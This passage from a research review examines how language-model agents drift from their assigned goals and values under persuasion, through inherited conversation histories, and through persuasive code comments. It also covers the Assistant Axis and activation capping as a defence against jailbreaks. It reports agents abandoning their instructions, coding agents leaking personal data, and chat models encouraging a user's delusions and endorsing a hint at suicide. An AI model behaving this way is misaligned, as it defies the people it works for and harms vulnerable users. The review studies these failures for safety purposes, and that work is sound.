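The two halves of the comparison used different questions, a basic problem that testing more models would not fix. The debate and persuasion tests covered moral dilemmas and safety requests, while the reading and research tests covered politics. A model may resist changing its beliefs on one subject but not on another. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested persuasion on six models in three domains and found that susceptibility varied widely between domains as well as between models.

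Claude's results show how this could distort a ranking. Geng and colleagues attribute its small shift under persuasion to its safety mechanism, which often makes it refuse the safety requests whatever the other model argues. Such refusals would do little to keep its views on rent control stable. So Claude may rank third in debate and first in reading because the subjects differ, rather than because it reacts differently to argument and to reading.

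Even two sets of political questions can give different results. *Progressive in Principle* compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, with their votes on actual Swiss ballot proposals. The models looked centre-left on the questionnaire but closer to the centre on the ballot proposals. If a model's measured starting position depends this much on the questions used, the measured distance it moves from that position may too.

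The choice of questions probably also raised the debate scores. The researchers selected cases on which the paired models disagreed, and a model may hold its position less firmly on those than on a typical question. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) found that earlier answers in a conversation moved later judgments about twice as much when the model was initially uncertain. The survey questions were not selected this way, so some of the gap between debate and reading may come from the questions rather than the arguments.

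The choice of opponents is another weakness of the ranking. The closed models, GPT-5 and Claude, had a different set of 30 dilemmas from the open models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, which suggests that each model argued only with the other in its pair. If so, GPT-5's 54.7% partly reflects how persuasive Claude is. A fair ranking would need the same dilemmas and the same opponent for every model.

### How far each half deserves its label

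Geng and colleagues call their persuasion non-adversarial. They did not instruct the arguing models to deceive, and they designed the tasks to resemble conversations that users might have with an assistant. The resulting shifts still count as induced drift because the persuasion was deliberate. However, the researchers tried five general techniques and did not optimise the arguments against each model, so a determined attacker might do much better.

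A stronger attack could only raise the ceiling, and it might have raised Claude's above the 43.2% that Claude reached after reading Scruton. Its effect on the ranking is harder to guess. GPT-5 might stay first, or another model might overtake it because of a weakness that ordinary arguments didn't expose.

The reading task is also an unusual example of ordinary use. The researchers chose the texts for their political leaning, and many of them argue for a political position. Kirk and Scruton were not addressing the model, but they were trying to persuade their readers. An agent that processes invoices and delivery notes would read much less persuasive text, so the reading scores may overstate the drift for that agent.

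Some of the smaller shifts may not be drift, because randomness in the output can make a model switch sides on a close question when it is asked twice. Temkit put each of his questions to the models ten times in fresh conversations and found that the most common answer came up 95.9% of the time on average. Models with that level of consistency would change about 4% to 8% of their answers if asked again. GPT-OSS's 6.7% after reading and 5.3% after research fall in that range. The comparison is rough because Temkit used other questions and mostly other models, and GPT-5's 1.7% after research shows that some models answer more consistently.

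Conservative texts moved Claude by 5 to 28 points on the agreement scale, while progressive texts moved it by less than 5. Random variation from repeated questioning cannot explain the large shifts after conservative texts, because it should have had about the same effect in both groups.

### Longer conversations and longer texts

Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion task from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude. The models' stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, but their actions kept changing. A tester who stopped after two rounds would therefore have seen most of the change in answers but missed much of the change in actions.

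They also gave four models about 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to read. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. They also report that after a certain point, beliefs stayed mostly stable even as the text grew much longer. In Temkit's experiment, five earlier exchanges moved a model's judgments as much as 50 did. These results come from a single context window, so they don't show what happens when an agent saves its conclusions and builds on them for months.

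To find out which parts of a text mattered, the researchers took three conservative and three progressive texts and masked the sentences most closely related to each of ten survey topics. With between 10 and 200 sentences masked, Grok-4 still switched sides in 83% to 90% of cases after the conservative texts and in 53% to 83% after the progressive ones. They conclude that the general framing of a text moves a model more than specific information does. But when Grok read only the related sentences, it also shifted in 77% to 90% of cases for the conservative texts and 63% to 73% for the progressive ones. Either the related sentences or the rest of the text seems to have been enough to shift this model, so a company might not be able to prevent the drift by filtering out passages on sensitive topics.

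It is unclear how long these changes last, because Geng and colleagues measured them immediately after the task. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) cites their results and asks whether such shifts reflect a fundamental change in the model's representations or just the role it is playing. Either would count as value drift while it lasts, since the definition concerns behaviour. But a role might disappear as soon as the agent switches tasks.

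### Later evidence

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a later version of the experiment or an independent repetition of both halves. Geng's AIhub summary, *The malleable mind* (2026), adds no data. It misleadingly describes Grok-4 as "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy, when the researchers only placed the text in the context window and did not change the model's parameters.

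*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) comes closest to replicating the reading half. It tested whether opinions that a model happens to read affect its choices. Swapping a Reddit post for one with the opposite opinion changed the probability of a choice by 56 percentage points in a decision about housing, 40 in one about energy and 28 in one about work. These figures compare two opposing posts, so the shift from a neutral starting point is smaller. They still suggest that reading can have a large effect without anyone arguing with the model.

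That study also included neutral texts, which Geng and colleagues did not use. A neutral text about work raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points compared with no text. Compared with that neutral text, the opinions about work no longer had a statistically significant effect. A ceiling on drift has to cover the whole change, but a researcher testing whether persuasion and reading work through the same weakness has to separate out the part that neutral text causes.

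*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) looked for a general readiness to give way in agents that had to write code or research a topic after an attempt to persuade them. It compared how often the agents changed their stance with how much their later work differed from that of agents that had held an equally long neutral conversation. Greater susceptibility did not reliably go with a larger change in the work (p-values ranged from 0.083 to 0.854). This is only indirect evidence about drift without an adversary, because the work followed deliberate persuasion and the comparison was between combinations of an assigned persona and a persuasion tactic, not between models. But if a general readiness to give way governed drift both with and without an adversary, one would expect the two measures to be related here, where the same agent held the conversation and did the work.

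## Trading and coding agents with and without pressure

The models in those experiments held opinions that nobody had assigned to them. Agents at work usually have an assigned goal, and their owners mainly want to know whether they will keep pursuing it. Researchers have tested this with agents that manage a simulated investment fund and agents that write software. Some runs included deliberate pressure to change course and others did not, so we can compare drift caused by an adversary with drift that arose without one.

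### An investment fund with two goals

Arike and colleagues built a simulation in which an agent manages the portfolio of a fictional fund. At each step, which represents a quarter, the agent receives money to invest and can look up companies' carbon emissions and buy or sell stocks. In the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the context window, the researchers assign it a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The competing goal is to maximise profit. High-emission stocks grow much faster than low-emission ones, so no purchase serves both goals.

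The experiment has four settings. In the baseline, the agent has only its instructions and an empty portfolio. In the pressure setting, it also reads about rival funds that earn more and receives complaints from investors, such as a pension fund that refuses to sacrifice retirees' benefits for environmental principles. None of these messages contains a direct instruction to change its goal. In the goal-switching setting, the agent is instructed to maximise profit until the fund reaches $5 billion, then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. It receives no messages arguing against the switch. The fourth setting is the same as goal switching, except that the agent also receives the pressure messages once the fund has reached $5 billion.

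The drift score is the fall from the baseline in the share of the budget that serves the assigned goal. It covers the whole evaluation phase, so it can make late drift look small. Suppose an agent has $10 million to invest in each of ten quarters, and puts 95% of its money into low-emission stocks in the baseline. In the test, it puts everything into them for five quarters and only half for the next five. That makes $75 million out of $100 million, so the drift is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. Over the last five quarters alone, it would be 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The researchers scored failures to sell separately, by comparing how much of the final portfolio was still in the wrong stocks.

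### More drift without persuasion than with it

The four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare later models. The scores are of historical interest, but the comparison between settings still matters.

When the system prompt stated the goal emphatically and ruled out the alternative, the persuasive messages alone caused little drift. Goal switching alone caused more, even though no one tried to persuade the agents. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept buying the right stocks but left more of the wrong ones unsold after longer profit phases. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to its goal, even after 64 quarters.

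This is a problem for the ceiling claim, because a tester who used only the persuasive messages would have found almost no drift and might have concluded that even less would occur without them. A longer run does not explain the difference for GPT-4o mini, since the goal-switching test lasted 26 quarters (16 of profit and ten of evaluation) and the pressure test lasted 30. However, only the goal-switching agents started the evaluation with a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. They also had to notice for themselves that the fund had passed $5 billion, so part of the drift may reflect a missed cue rather than a changed priority.

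It seems fair to treat goal switching as a rough imitation of ordinary work, because the agents were following a legitimate instruction and companies tell their staff to pursue one target this year and another the next. One could still question whether the drift was natural, since the researchers designed the profit phase and regenerated it if an agent ended up with less than 95% of its portfolio in high-growth stocks.

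Adding the persuasive messages to goal switching increased the drift. This fits a weaker version of the ceiling claim, that an agent with the same history drifts at least as much with pressure as without it. The full claim failed when the pressured and unpressured agents had different histories.

Pressure may also have changed the kind of drift. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent which goal it was generally following. After goal switching alone, agents that named a drifted goal almost always described a mixture of the original and competing goals. With pressure added, they named the competing goal much more often. An estimate of natural drift based on pressured runs could therefore be wrong about both which goal the agent ends up following and how far it drifts.

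The evidence that models rank the same with and without pressure is mixed. In goal switching, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least and GPT-4o mini most in both conditions. This supports the ranking claim, but each model's runs all continued from a single generated profit phase, so a peculiarity of that phase could have affected both results. In another pressure test, which assigned profit as the goal and used a less emphatic prompt, Sonnet's drift exceeded 0.9 while GPT-4o mini's was between 0.5 and 0.6. This reversal does not refute the ranking claim, because both the goal and the prompt had changed. Still, a buyer who saw only those pressure scores would have rejected the model that drifted least in goal switching.

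### The agent's own past as a push

Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents drifted because they were continuing a pattern. After 32 quarters of buying high-growth stocks, an agent's context window contains 32 examples of itself doing so, and these can influence the agent even though nobody wrote them to persuade it. To test this, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same total length, and most of the drift disappeared. In another test, they emptied the context window but left the portfolio as it was, and drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. They considered the evidence only suggestive because most of their correlations were not statistically significant.

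They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase that Sonnet had generated than when it continued its own. Sonnet had never drifted in its investment decisions in 240 runs, but it sometimes did after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) centres on such swaps. It uses the same simulation with models from 2025, and keeps GPT-4o mini for comparison. This time the assigned goal was profit and the messages pushed towards cutting emissions. Over 30 steps under pressure, every newer model stayed at zero drift apart from minor fluctuations. Each model had only ten runs, too few to rule out drift in as many as a quarter of runs, but GPT-4o mini did drift under the same pressure.

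The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more steps while the pressure continued. *Inherited drift* is the drift an agent shows after taking over a history in which another agent had already drifted. The table compares inherited drift with the results of two further tests. "Thinking" versions write out intermediate reasoning before they act.

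| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | Followed the system prompt when a user contradicted it | Adopted a new goal when the system prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Held | In every run | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Held | In every run | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Rarely | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | More often than the standard version | Yes |
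| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Rarely | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Rarely | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Third most often | No |

Even the two models that resisted drift did not do so in every experiment. In another experiment, GPT-4o mini completed a 32-step phase of cutting emissions and ten steps of the profit phase before the tested model took over. Only GPT-5.1 then consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

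### What the inherited score measures

Menon and colleagues changed the drift score so that an agent could recover from a temporary lapse. At each step, they compared the money in stocks that served the goal, $B_s$, with the money in stocks that served the competing goal, $B_m$, as a share of the total budget $B$:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_s - B_m}{B}.$$

An agent with 75% of its money in high-growth stocks and 25% in low-emission ones has a drift score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Because the drift score includes existing holdings, an agent that takes over a portfolio of the wrong stocks has a high score before it makes any decisions.

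This does not account for the result in the standard versions of Qwen and Gemini, because they generally took actions that increased the drift. Other cases are less clear. In the handovers after goal switching, most models invested new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings. Qwen did the same in a run without a handover. It described two low-emission stocks as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. This seems more like reluctance to undo earlier decisions than a new priority.

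The researchers counted this as drift because their prompt explicitly required the agent to use all its funds, including existing investments. GPT-5-mini also struggled to recover after a takeover when the prompt lacked that sentence, but consistently kept to its goal when it was included. So some inherited drift may come from unclear instructions. A company that knew which instruction was missing could fix that part by adding a line to the prompt.

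### Obedience did not predict resistance

If a single trait determined how easily an agent changes course, testers could look for it with a quick test. An obvious candidate is to check whether the agent follows its system prompt when another instruction contradicts it. Menon and colleagues assigned the profit goal in the system prompt, immediately added a user message telling the agent to minimise emissions, and applied no further pressure. They then counted how many of ten runs stayed close to the profit goal.

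Qwen did better on this test than every model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it readily adopted drift from GPT-4o mini. The Gemini models usually followed the user instead, but resisted drift better than Qwen in several of the other experiments. A buyer could not have spotted Qwen's weakness from its obedience on this test, but obedience may still matter, because the two GPT-5 models did best on both kinds of test.

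In a second simulation, an agent orders the queue in an emergency room. Its assigned goal is to put insured patients first, and the pressure comes from reports of deaths and complaints that favour treating the sickest first. The drift score is the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the largest number that could be wrong. With two insured and two uninsured patients, up to four pairs can be wrong. If one uninsured patient is first and the other is last, two pairs are wrong and the drift is 0.5.

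Here, the only newer models that drifted under pressure were the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when models took over a pressured run from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen still drifted notably, so the direct pressure test would have singled out the wrong models. This is weak evidence against the ranking claim, because the experiment used only five runs per model and Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task may have made recovery easier. It is also a reason not to assume that inherited drift is equally serious in every job.

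### Does inherited drift refute the ceiling claim?

A tester who stopped after the 30 pressured steps would have put the upper limit on Qwen's drift near zero, but its drift after the handover was well above that. The pressured test missed this because a model that resists pressure fills its context window with its own steady decisions, so the test doesn't measure how 30 steps of bad ones would affect it. GPT-4o mini's drift had also triggered messages praising the fund's change of direction, which a steady agent would not receive.

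The steadiness may have come partly from repetition, since Arike and colleagues pointed out that an agent under pressure alone can stay on course by repeating its early responses. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and found that Qwen and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. The pressure in that phase favoured the old goal, so it could also explain this result. But if these models mostly do what the record in their context suggests, they would look robust when the record is their own and unreliable when it is someone else's.

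However, the result is an incomplete counterexample to the ceiling claim, because the claim concerns natural drift and the drift here was induced. The experimenters chose a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted under deliberate pressure, and the pressure continued after the takeover. The experiment therefore shows only that one adversarial test found less drift than another. To refute the ceiling claim, researchers would need to start with a history that had drifted without an adversary, have a model take over without pressure, and find more drift than a serious test had found.

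All of this is plausible. GPT-4o mini had already drifted without any persuasion in Arike and colleagues' goal-switching runs. Handovers between models are also common enough for software companies to support them. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) note in *The Handoff Tax* that coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code let users switch models mid-task, typically because a cheap model has got stuck. The UK's AI Security Institute runs tests in which a model continues another's attempt at sabotage. It regards these tests as less direct evidence than unprompted behaviour because the model may never meet such a situation, but notes that one model could inherit another's work in a research environment that uses several models.

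The theorem covers only the histories available to the tester, so a defender of the ceiling could fairly reply that the search was too narrow. On this view, if a deployment allows handovers, the tester should include histories written by other models, and a test that included GPT-4o mini's run would have detected the drift. This reply helps less with the test actually run, because its low score didn't show that an important kind of history was missing.

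Including handovers also makes the search much larger. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared nine models on conversations in which one model handled the last turn after another had handled the rest. The effect depended on which model followed which, and a switch that was harmful in one direction could be neutral or helpful in the other. The changes were small, at most about 0.04 either way, and were in task performance, not values. But if inherited drift also depends on which model follows which, nine models give 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs to test, and the tester still has to choose when the handover happens and what the first model has done by then.

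It may be easier to change the handover. Ganz and colleagues had a stronger model take over coding problems from a weaker one. With the full record of the weaker model's work, the stronger model recovered 47% of the difference in success rate between the two Claude models they tested and 36% for two GPT models. With only the edited files, it recovered 64% and 84%, respectively. This is consistent with the earlier trading result, where emptying the context window kept drift from growing even though the portfolio stayed the same. Both results suggest that the record of past decisions does more harm than the state of the work. But when weaker models took over from stronger ones, they did worse without the stronger model's notes. Ganz and colleagues measured only solved problems and expense, so someone would still have to test whether the same change reduces drift in values.

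### Coding agents and persuasive comments

The trading simulation forces a choice between two extreme goals, which few real jobs do. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, a team that largely overlaps with Menon's, tested smaller conflicts in more realistic work. Their agents added features to a small software project while following a rule in a file of project instructions. Each rule favoured one value over another:

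- In the pair of utility and privacy, the rule required the agent either to send users' data in full for analysis or to anonymise it.
- In the pair of convenience and security, it required the agent either to write the passwords of test accounts into the code or to keep them out.
- In the pair of efficiency and security, it required the agent either to rely on an earlier login check or to repeat the check before sensitive operations.

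The researchers tested both versions of each rule, with and without code comments that argued for breaking it. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip about speed to a notice that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem. They ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 ten times in every condition, for a total of 360 runs and 4,320 tasks. Each run had 12 tasks in random order, so a rise in violations over the run cannot be due to harder tasks being placed last.

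The comments sometimes had an extreme effect. With arguments for privacy in the comments, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking a rule that required full user data to breaking it almost every time. Its violation rate for a rule that favoured efficiency rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth task when the comments contained arguments for security.

Some agents that obeyed the most severe comments may not have changed their values. Those comments were written as company orders and warned that management would hear of any violation, so an agent may have concluded, as a new employee might, that the rule had changed. The trading messages avoided this problem because they never gave a direct instruction.

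Haiku 4.5 showed the largest contrast between pressured and unpressured work. It rarely broke a rule when the code contained no persuasive comments. With comments, it broke the utility rule often and the convenience rule more and more often, though it mostly kept to the efficiency rule. Its drift under pressure was therefore a ceiling on its drift without pressure, but a company that used the pressured results to estimate ordinary drift would have greatly overestimated it.

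In the convenience condition, however, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 left out the required passwords increasingly often as the run went on, even without persuasive comments. If this was natural drift, it happened within 12 tasks. It would also count against the ranking claim, because Grok was less affected than Haiku by the pressure towards privacy but broke the convenience rule more often when there was no pressure.

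Saebo and colleagues conclude that the violations may simply have been failures of capability. They counted a violation whenever none of the listed passwords appeared in the code, so an agent that forgot the rule scored the same as one that objected to it. They also had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, look for clear signs that a violation was intentional, and it did not find planned violations to match.

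That conclusion is plausible but not certain, since an agent can change its priorities without announcing it. Forgetting is also an imperfect explanation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that in long conversations without an attacker, models stop following rules about what to leave out, while rules about what to do last longer. The password rule told the agents to do something, so that finding would predict that it lasts longer. But the study tested only formatting rules, and its results may not carry over to code. Running the same tasks with an equally arbitrary rule unrelated to any value, such as a required line of text at the top of each file, could separate the explanations. If agents dropped that line just as often, forgetting would be enough to explain the missing passwords.

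### The direction of change

Under pressure, the coding agents GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned rules that opposed privacy or security, but almost never abandoned rules that protected them. Saebo and colleagues infer that these models hold some values more strongly than others. Comments about lost accuracy, however, persuaded Grok to send out personal data despite a rule that allowed no exceptions. Grok openly described leaving the data unanonymised in its messages to the user.

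The older trading results show how much a ceiling can depend on the direction of the pressure. With the less emphatic prompt, the four models' drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the pressure favoured profit over emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it favoured emissions over profit. A tester who pushed only towards profit would have set a ceiling of 0.37 or less for every model, and all four would have exceeded it in the other direction. The ceiling would be wrong whether the difference came from the models' own preferences or from one set of messages being more persuasive, and Arike and colleagues could not say which was the cause.

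Testing an agent in the direction it drifts naturally is harder than it sounds, because a safety tester will tend to push it to be less careful. Many models may resist that change most, so a reassuring score is little evidence of whether they would become more careful.

Natural drift may well go the other way. Long-running agents often summarise the older part of their context window to make room, a step known as *compaction*. *Governance Decay* (2026) measured how this affects rules given early in a session, with only harmless tasks in between. Across seven models, violations rose by 62 percentage points for a ban on emailing people outside the company, and by 67 for a ban on emails in languages other than English. Compaction had little effect on rules against requests that the models would have refused anyway. An agent that loses a company's rule presumably falls back on whatever its training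 favours, which is also the direction in which the persuasive comments worked best.

Losing a rule can still make an agent less safe. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a failure, again without an attacker, in which an agent resumes a task but no longer follows safety constraints from earlier in the session. A model may refuse to help with a crime however long the session has lasted, but it has no such default for a payment limit that one company set earlier in the session.

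Outsiders could also exploit a tendency to drift towards caution. Saebo and colleagues warn that someone with access to the code could invent security concerns to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions.

Pushing in both directions is an obvious improvement, but it doesn't scale well. The three pairs in the coding study already required six kinds of test, and ten values that can each give way to any other would produce 10 × 9 = 90 directions. A tester could reduce the number by first letting the agent work without pressure, noting which rules it drops, and then applying adversarial pressure only in those directions.

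## Conversations that move a model away from its usual character

Researchers can't tell from an agent's answers or purchases alone whether deliberate pressure and ordinary use change it through the same internal process. If they do, an agent that gives way easily under attack might also drift easily in ordinary use, which would be a reason to expect the ranking claim to hold. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for such a shared process in *The Assistant Axis*. They tracked the internal state of three chat models, both when a prompt told the model to play a harmful character and when a simulated user only wanted to talk.

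The models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their parameters are public, so outside researchers can inspect their internal computations, which they can't do with most commercial models.

### How the axis is computed

A chat model normally answers as a helpful AI assistant, a character its developer trained it to play. It can also play other characters, and Lu and colleagues wanted to know what changes inside the model when it does.

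As a model writes a reply, it computes thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for each token at each of its layers. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per character. Another model judged how fully each reply took on the character, and the researchers discarded replies that didn't take it on. They averaged the activations over all tokens in the remaining replies, usually at a middle layer, which gave one long list of numbers per character. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally.

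The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{a} - \bar{r},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average for normal replies and $\bar{r}$ the average over all the characters that the model fully played. To locate a new reply on the axis, one averages its activations to get $h$ and calculates the projection

$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (8, 3) for normal replies and (2, 3) for the characters. Then $v$ is (6, 0), and the projection is the first number. A reply with activations (5, 9) has a projection of 5, halfway between normal behaviour and the average character. The second number doesn't affect the projection, however unusual it is.

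A low projection therefore means that the model's internal state looks more like role-play than like its normal state. The projection doesn't identify which character the model is playing, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant.

Lu and colleagues also searched for the direction along which the characters differed most from one another, without using the normal replies. In all three models, this direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, so the axis is not just an artefact of the subtraction. Evaluators and consultants were near one end, ghosts and bards were near the other, and the model's normal state was almost at the evaluators' end.

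Moving a model along the axis also changes its behaviour. The researchers did this by *steering*, or adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes. When they steered Qwen away from the assistant and asked it to act as a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful replies to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

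### Which conversations move a model

To study drift without a jailbreak, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile. Each simulator model had 100 conversations of each kind with each of the three tested models, for a total of about 3,600 conversations of up to 15 turns.

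Coding conversations kept all three models close to their usual character. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved them away from it, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations, while Qwen had low projections in both philosophy and therapy. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

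The researchers grouped users' messages by meaning to see which preceded high or low projections. Models kept their usual character after requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions. They moved away from it when users revealed emotional distress, pressed them to reflect on how they work, or demanded to know what their experience was like.

The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where it was before. But the messages came from all four kinds of conversation, so a statistical model could explain much of the variation just by distinguishing coding from therapy, which makes the conclusion less certain.

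This drift may also not have been fully natural. Lu and colleagues didn't instruct the simulated users to break the model's safety training, but they did tell them in the prompt that they were role-playing to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in their partner. A real person with a coding problem isn't trying to do that. The instruction may have made the drift larger than real users would cause, though it doesn't explain why therapy moved the models more than coding did, because it applied to every kind of conversation. Lu and colleagues had people check that the transcripts read naturally, and they recommend repeating the study with human users.

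### From position to harmful replies

A lower projection matters for value drift only if the model also behaves differently. Lu and colleagues tested this in two-turn conversations. They first prompted the model to play one of the 275 characters and answer a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They combined 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions and compared the model's position after the first turn with its rate of harmful replies in the second.

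The farther the model was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often it gave a harmful reply. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models near the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful replies. Farther from that end, the character mattered a great deal, and the demon gave more harmful replies than the angel.

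However, every first turn in this test was an instruction to play a character, so the relation between position and harm comes entirely from deliberate changes. A model that reaches the same position while comforting a distressed user might be either more or less likely to help with ransomware. Using this relation to estimate the harm from ordinary drift would first require running the same test after ordinary conversations.

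### Three sources of drift

Lu and colleagues distinguish drift caused by a single deliberate prompt, by a user who slowly escalates, and by the content of the conversation itself. They do not formally sort their example conversations into these categories, but three of the examples fit fairly well.

| Source | Example | What happened | Type of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deliberate prompt | A prompt tells Qwen to play a character who profits from crime | Qwen left its usual character at once and gave unethical advice, but practical questions gradually brought it back | Induced |
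| Slow escalation | A user keeps insisting that Qwen is conscious and rejects its cautious answers | Qwen moved away over many turns and came to encourage the user's delusions | Unclear |
| Content alone | A distressed user grows attached to Llama and withdraws from other people | Llama moved away slowly, claimed a special bond with the user and endorsed a hint at suicide | Natural |

The escalating user is hard to classify. This user clearly wants different answers, but thinks they are uncovering something about Qwen rather than changing it. Under the definition used here, drift is induced only if the user means to cause it, and a company often couldn't tell from the transcript whether the user did.

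The effect of the deliberate prompt also faded after Qwen had answered enough ordinary questions. Qwen returned to its normal range, and in half of the reruns it refused the next harmful request. In the conversation about consciousness, Qwen stayed far from its assistant character while the user kept pressing. A test that scores only the first reply after a jailbreak would miss this difference, which affects how much harm a model does over a long conversation.

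### One intervention for both kinds of drift

To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which stops the projection from falling below a threshold $\tau$. With $v$ scaled to length 1, it changes the activations as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 10. If the projection is 13, the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the projection is 6, the minimum of −4 and 0 is −4, so the operation adds $4v$ and raises the projection to 10. The operation therefore sets a lower limit, despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies similar operations to other directions and calls this a floor.

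Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama, at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They measured deliberate drift with 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character. Without capping, such jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary. Even a 60% reduction from those starting rates would mean that about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks still produced harmful replies.

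To test capping against unplanned drift, the researchers switched it on and replayed the user messages from conversations that had gone wrong. Qwen now discussed consciousness cautiously and no longer encouraged the user's delusions. Llama identified the signs of serious distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

Lu and colleagues chose the threshold and layers for their effect on jailbreaks, and the same setting then helped in conversations without jailbreaks. This is the strongest evidence so far for a link between induced and natural drift, because a setting chosen for one would probably not work on the other if the two had nothing in common inside the model.

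However, the result for deliberate drift rests on 1,100 prompts, while the result for drift without a jailbreak rests on only a handful of replayed conversations, with no rates of harm. The researchers presented these conversations because they had gone badly, and a model's output varies from run to run, so some might have gone better the second time even without capping. Replaying each conversation many times with and without capping would show whether capping caused the improvement. On the other hand, the replays may have been harder than real use, since the simulated user kept escalating as if the model were still encouraging them.

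Capping may also change many of the model's normal replies, because the threshold lies roughly at their average projection and many may fall below it. Anthropic, however, describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour alone.

### Why a shared direction does not give a ranking

Even if attacks and conversation move models along the same axis, the model that an attack moves most may not be the one that conversation moves most, so a shared axis doesn't establish the ranking claim. Suppose an attack lowers model X's projection by 10 and an emotional conversation lowers it by 2, while the figures for model Y are 6 and 5. Capping could protect both models in both situations, but X is more vulnerable to the attack and Y drifts more in conversation.

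A remedy can also work on problems with different causes. Paracetamol lowers fevers from both flu and malaria, but that doesn't mean a person's resistance to one predicts their resistance to the other. Capping might similarly keep a model in its usual character regardless of what was moving it away.

*ContextEcho* illustrates this with a simpler remedy, a short exchange of about 78 tokens inserted into long coding sessions. The exchange largely restored the models' usual manner, but it also raised models that had hardly drifted to top scores. *ContextEcho* therefore concludes that the exchange was a general reset rather than a correction for drift.

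There is also some evidence that different internal changes can move a model along such an axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction between an assistant and role-playing characters, which it treats as a measuring scale rather than the only correct direction. It broke the model's activations down into separate features and found more than one group of features that moved the model along this scale. An attack and an emotional conversation might therefore act on different features and still lower the model's projection onto the same direction.

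Lu and colleagues' data are not enough to answer this question, because they cover only three models and a ranking test needs about 20. The order could also depend on the topic, since Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations and Gemma had some trouble with writing. Raw projections are not comparable between models either, because each model's activations have their own scale. One would have to rescale them, for example by expressing each shift as a share of the distance between that model's normal state and its average character.

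The harm scores are also hard to compare. After a jailbreak, the researchers counted answers to harmful requests, whereas in the long conversations the harm was the model encouraging a delusion or a user's isolation. Because the scores measure different harms, we can't use their ratio to estimate the size of natural drift, or check whether the jailbreak score is an upper limit on the score from long conversations.

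### Newer models and longer sessions

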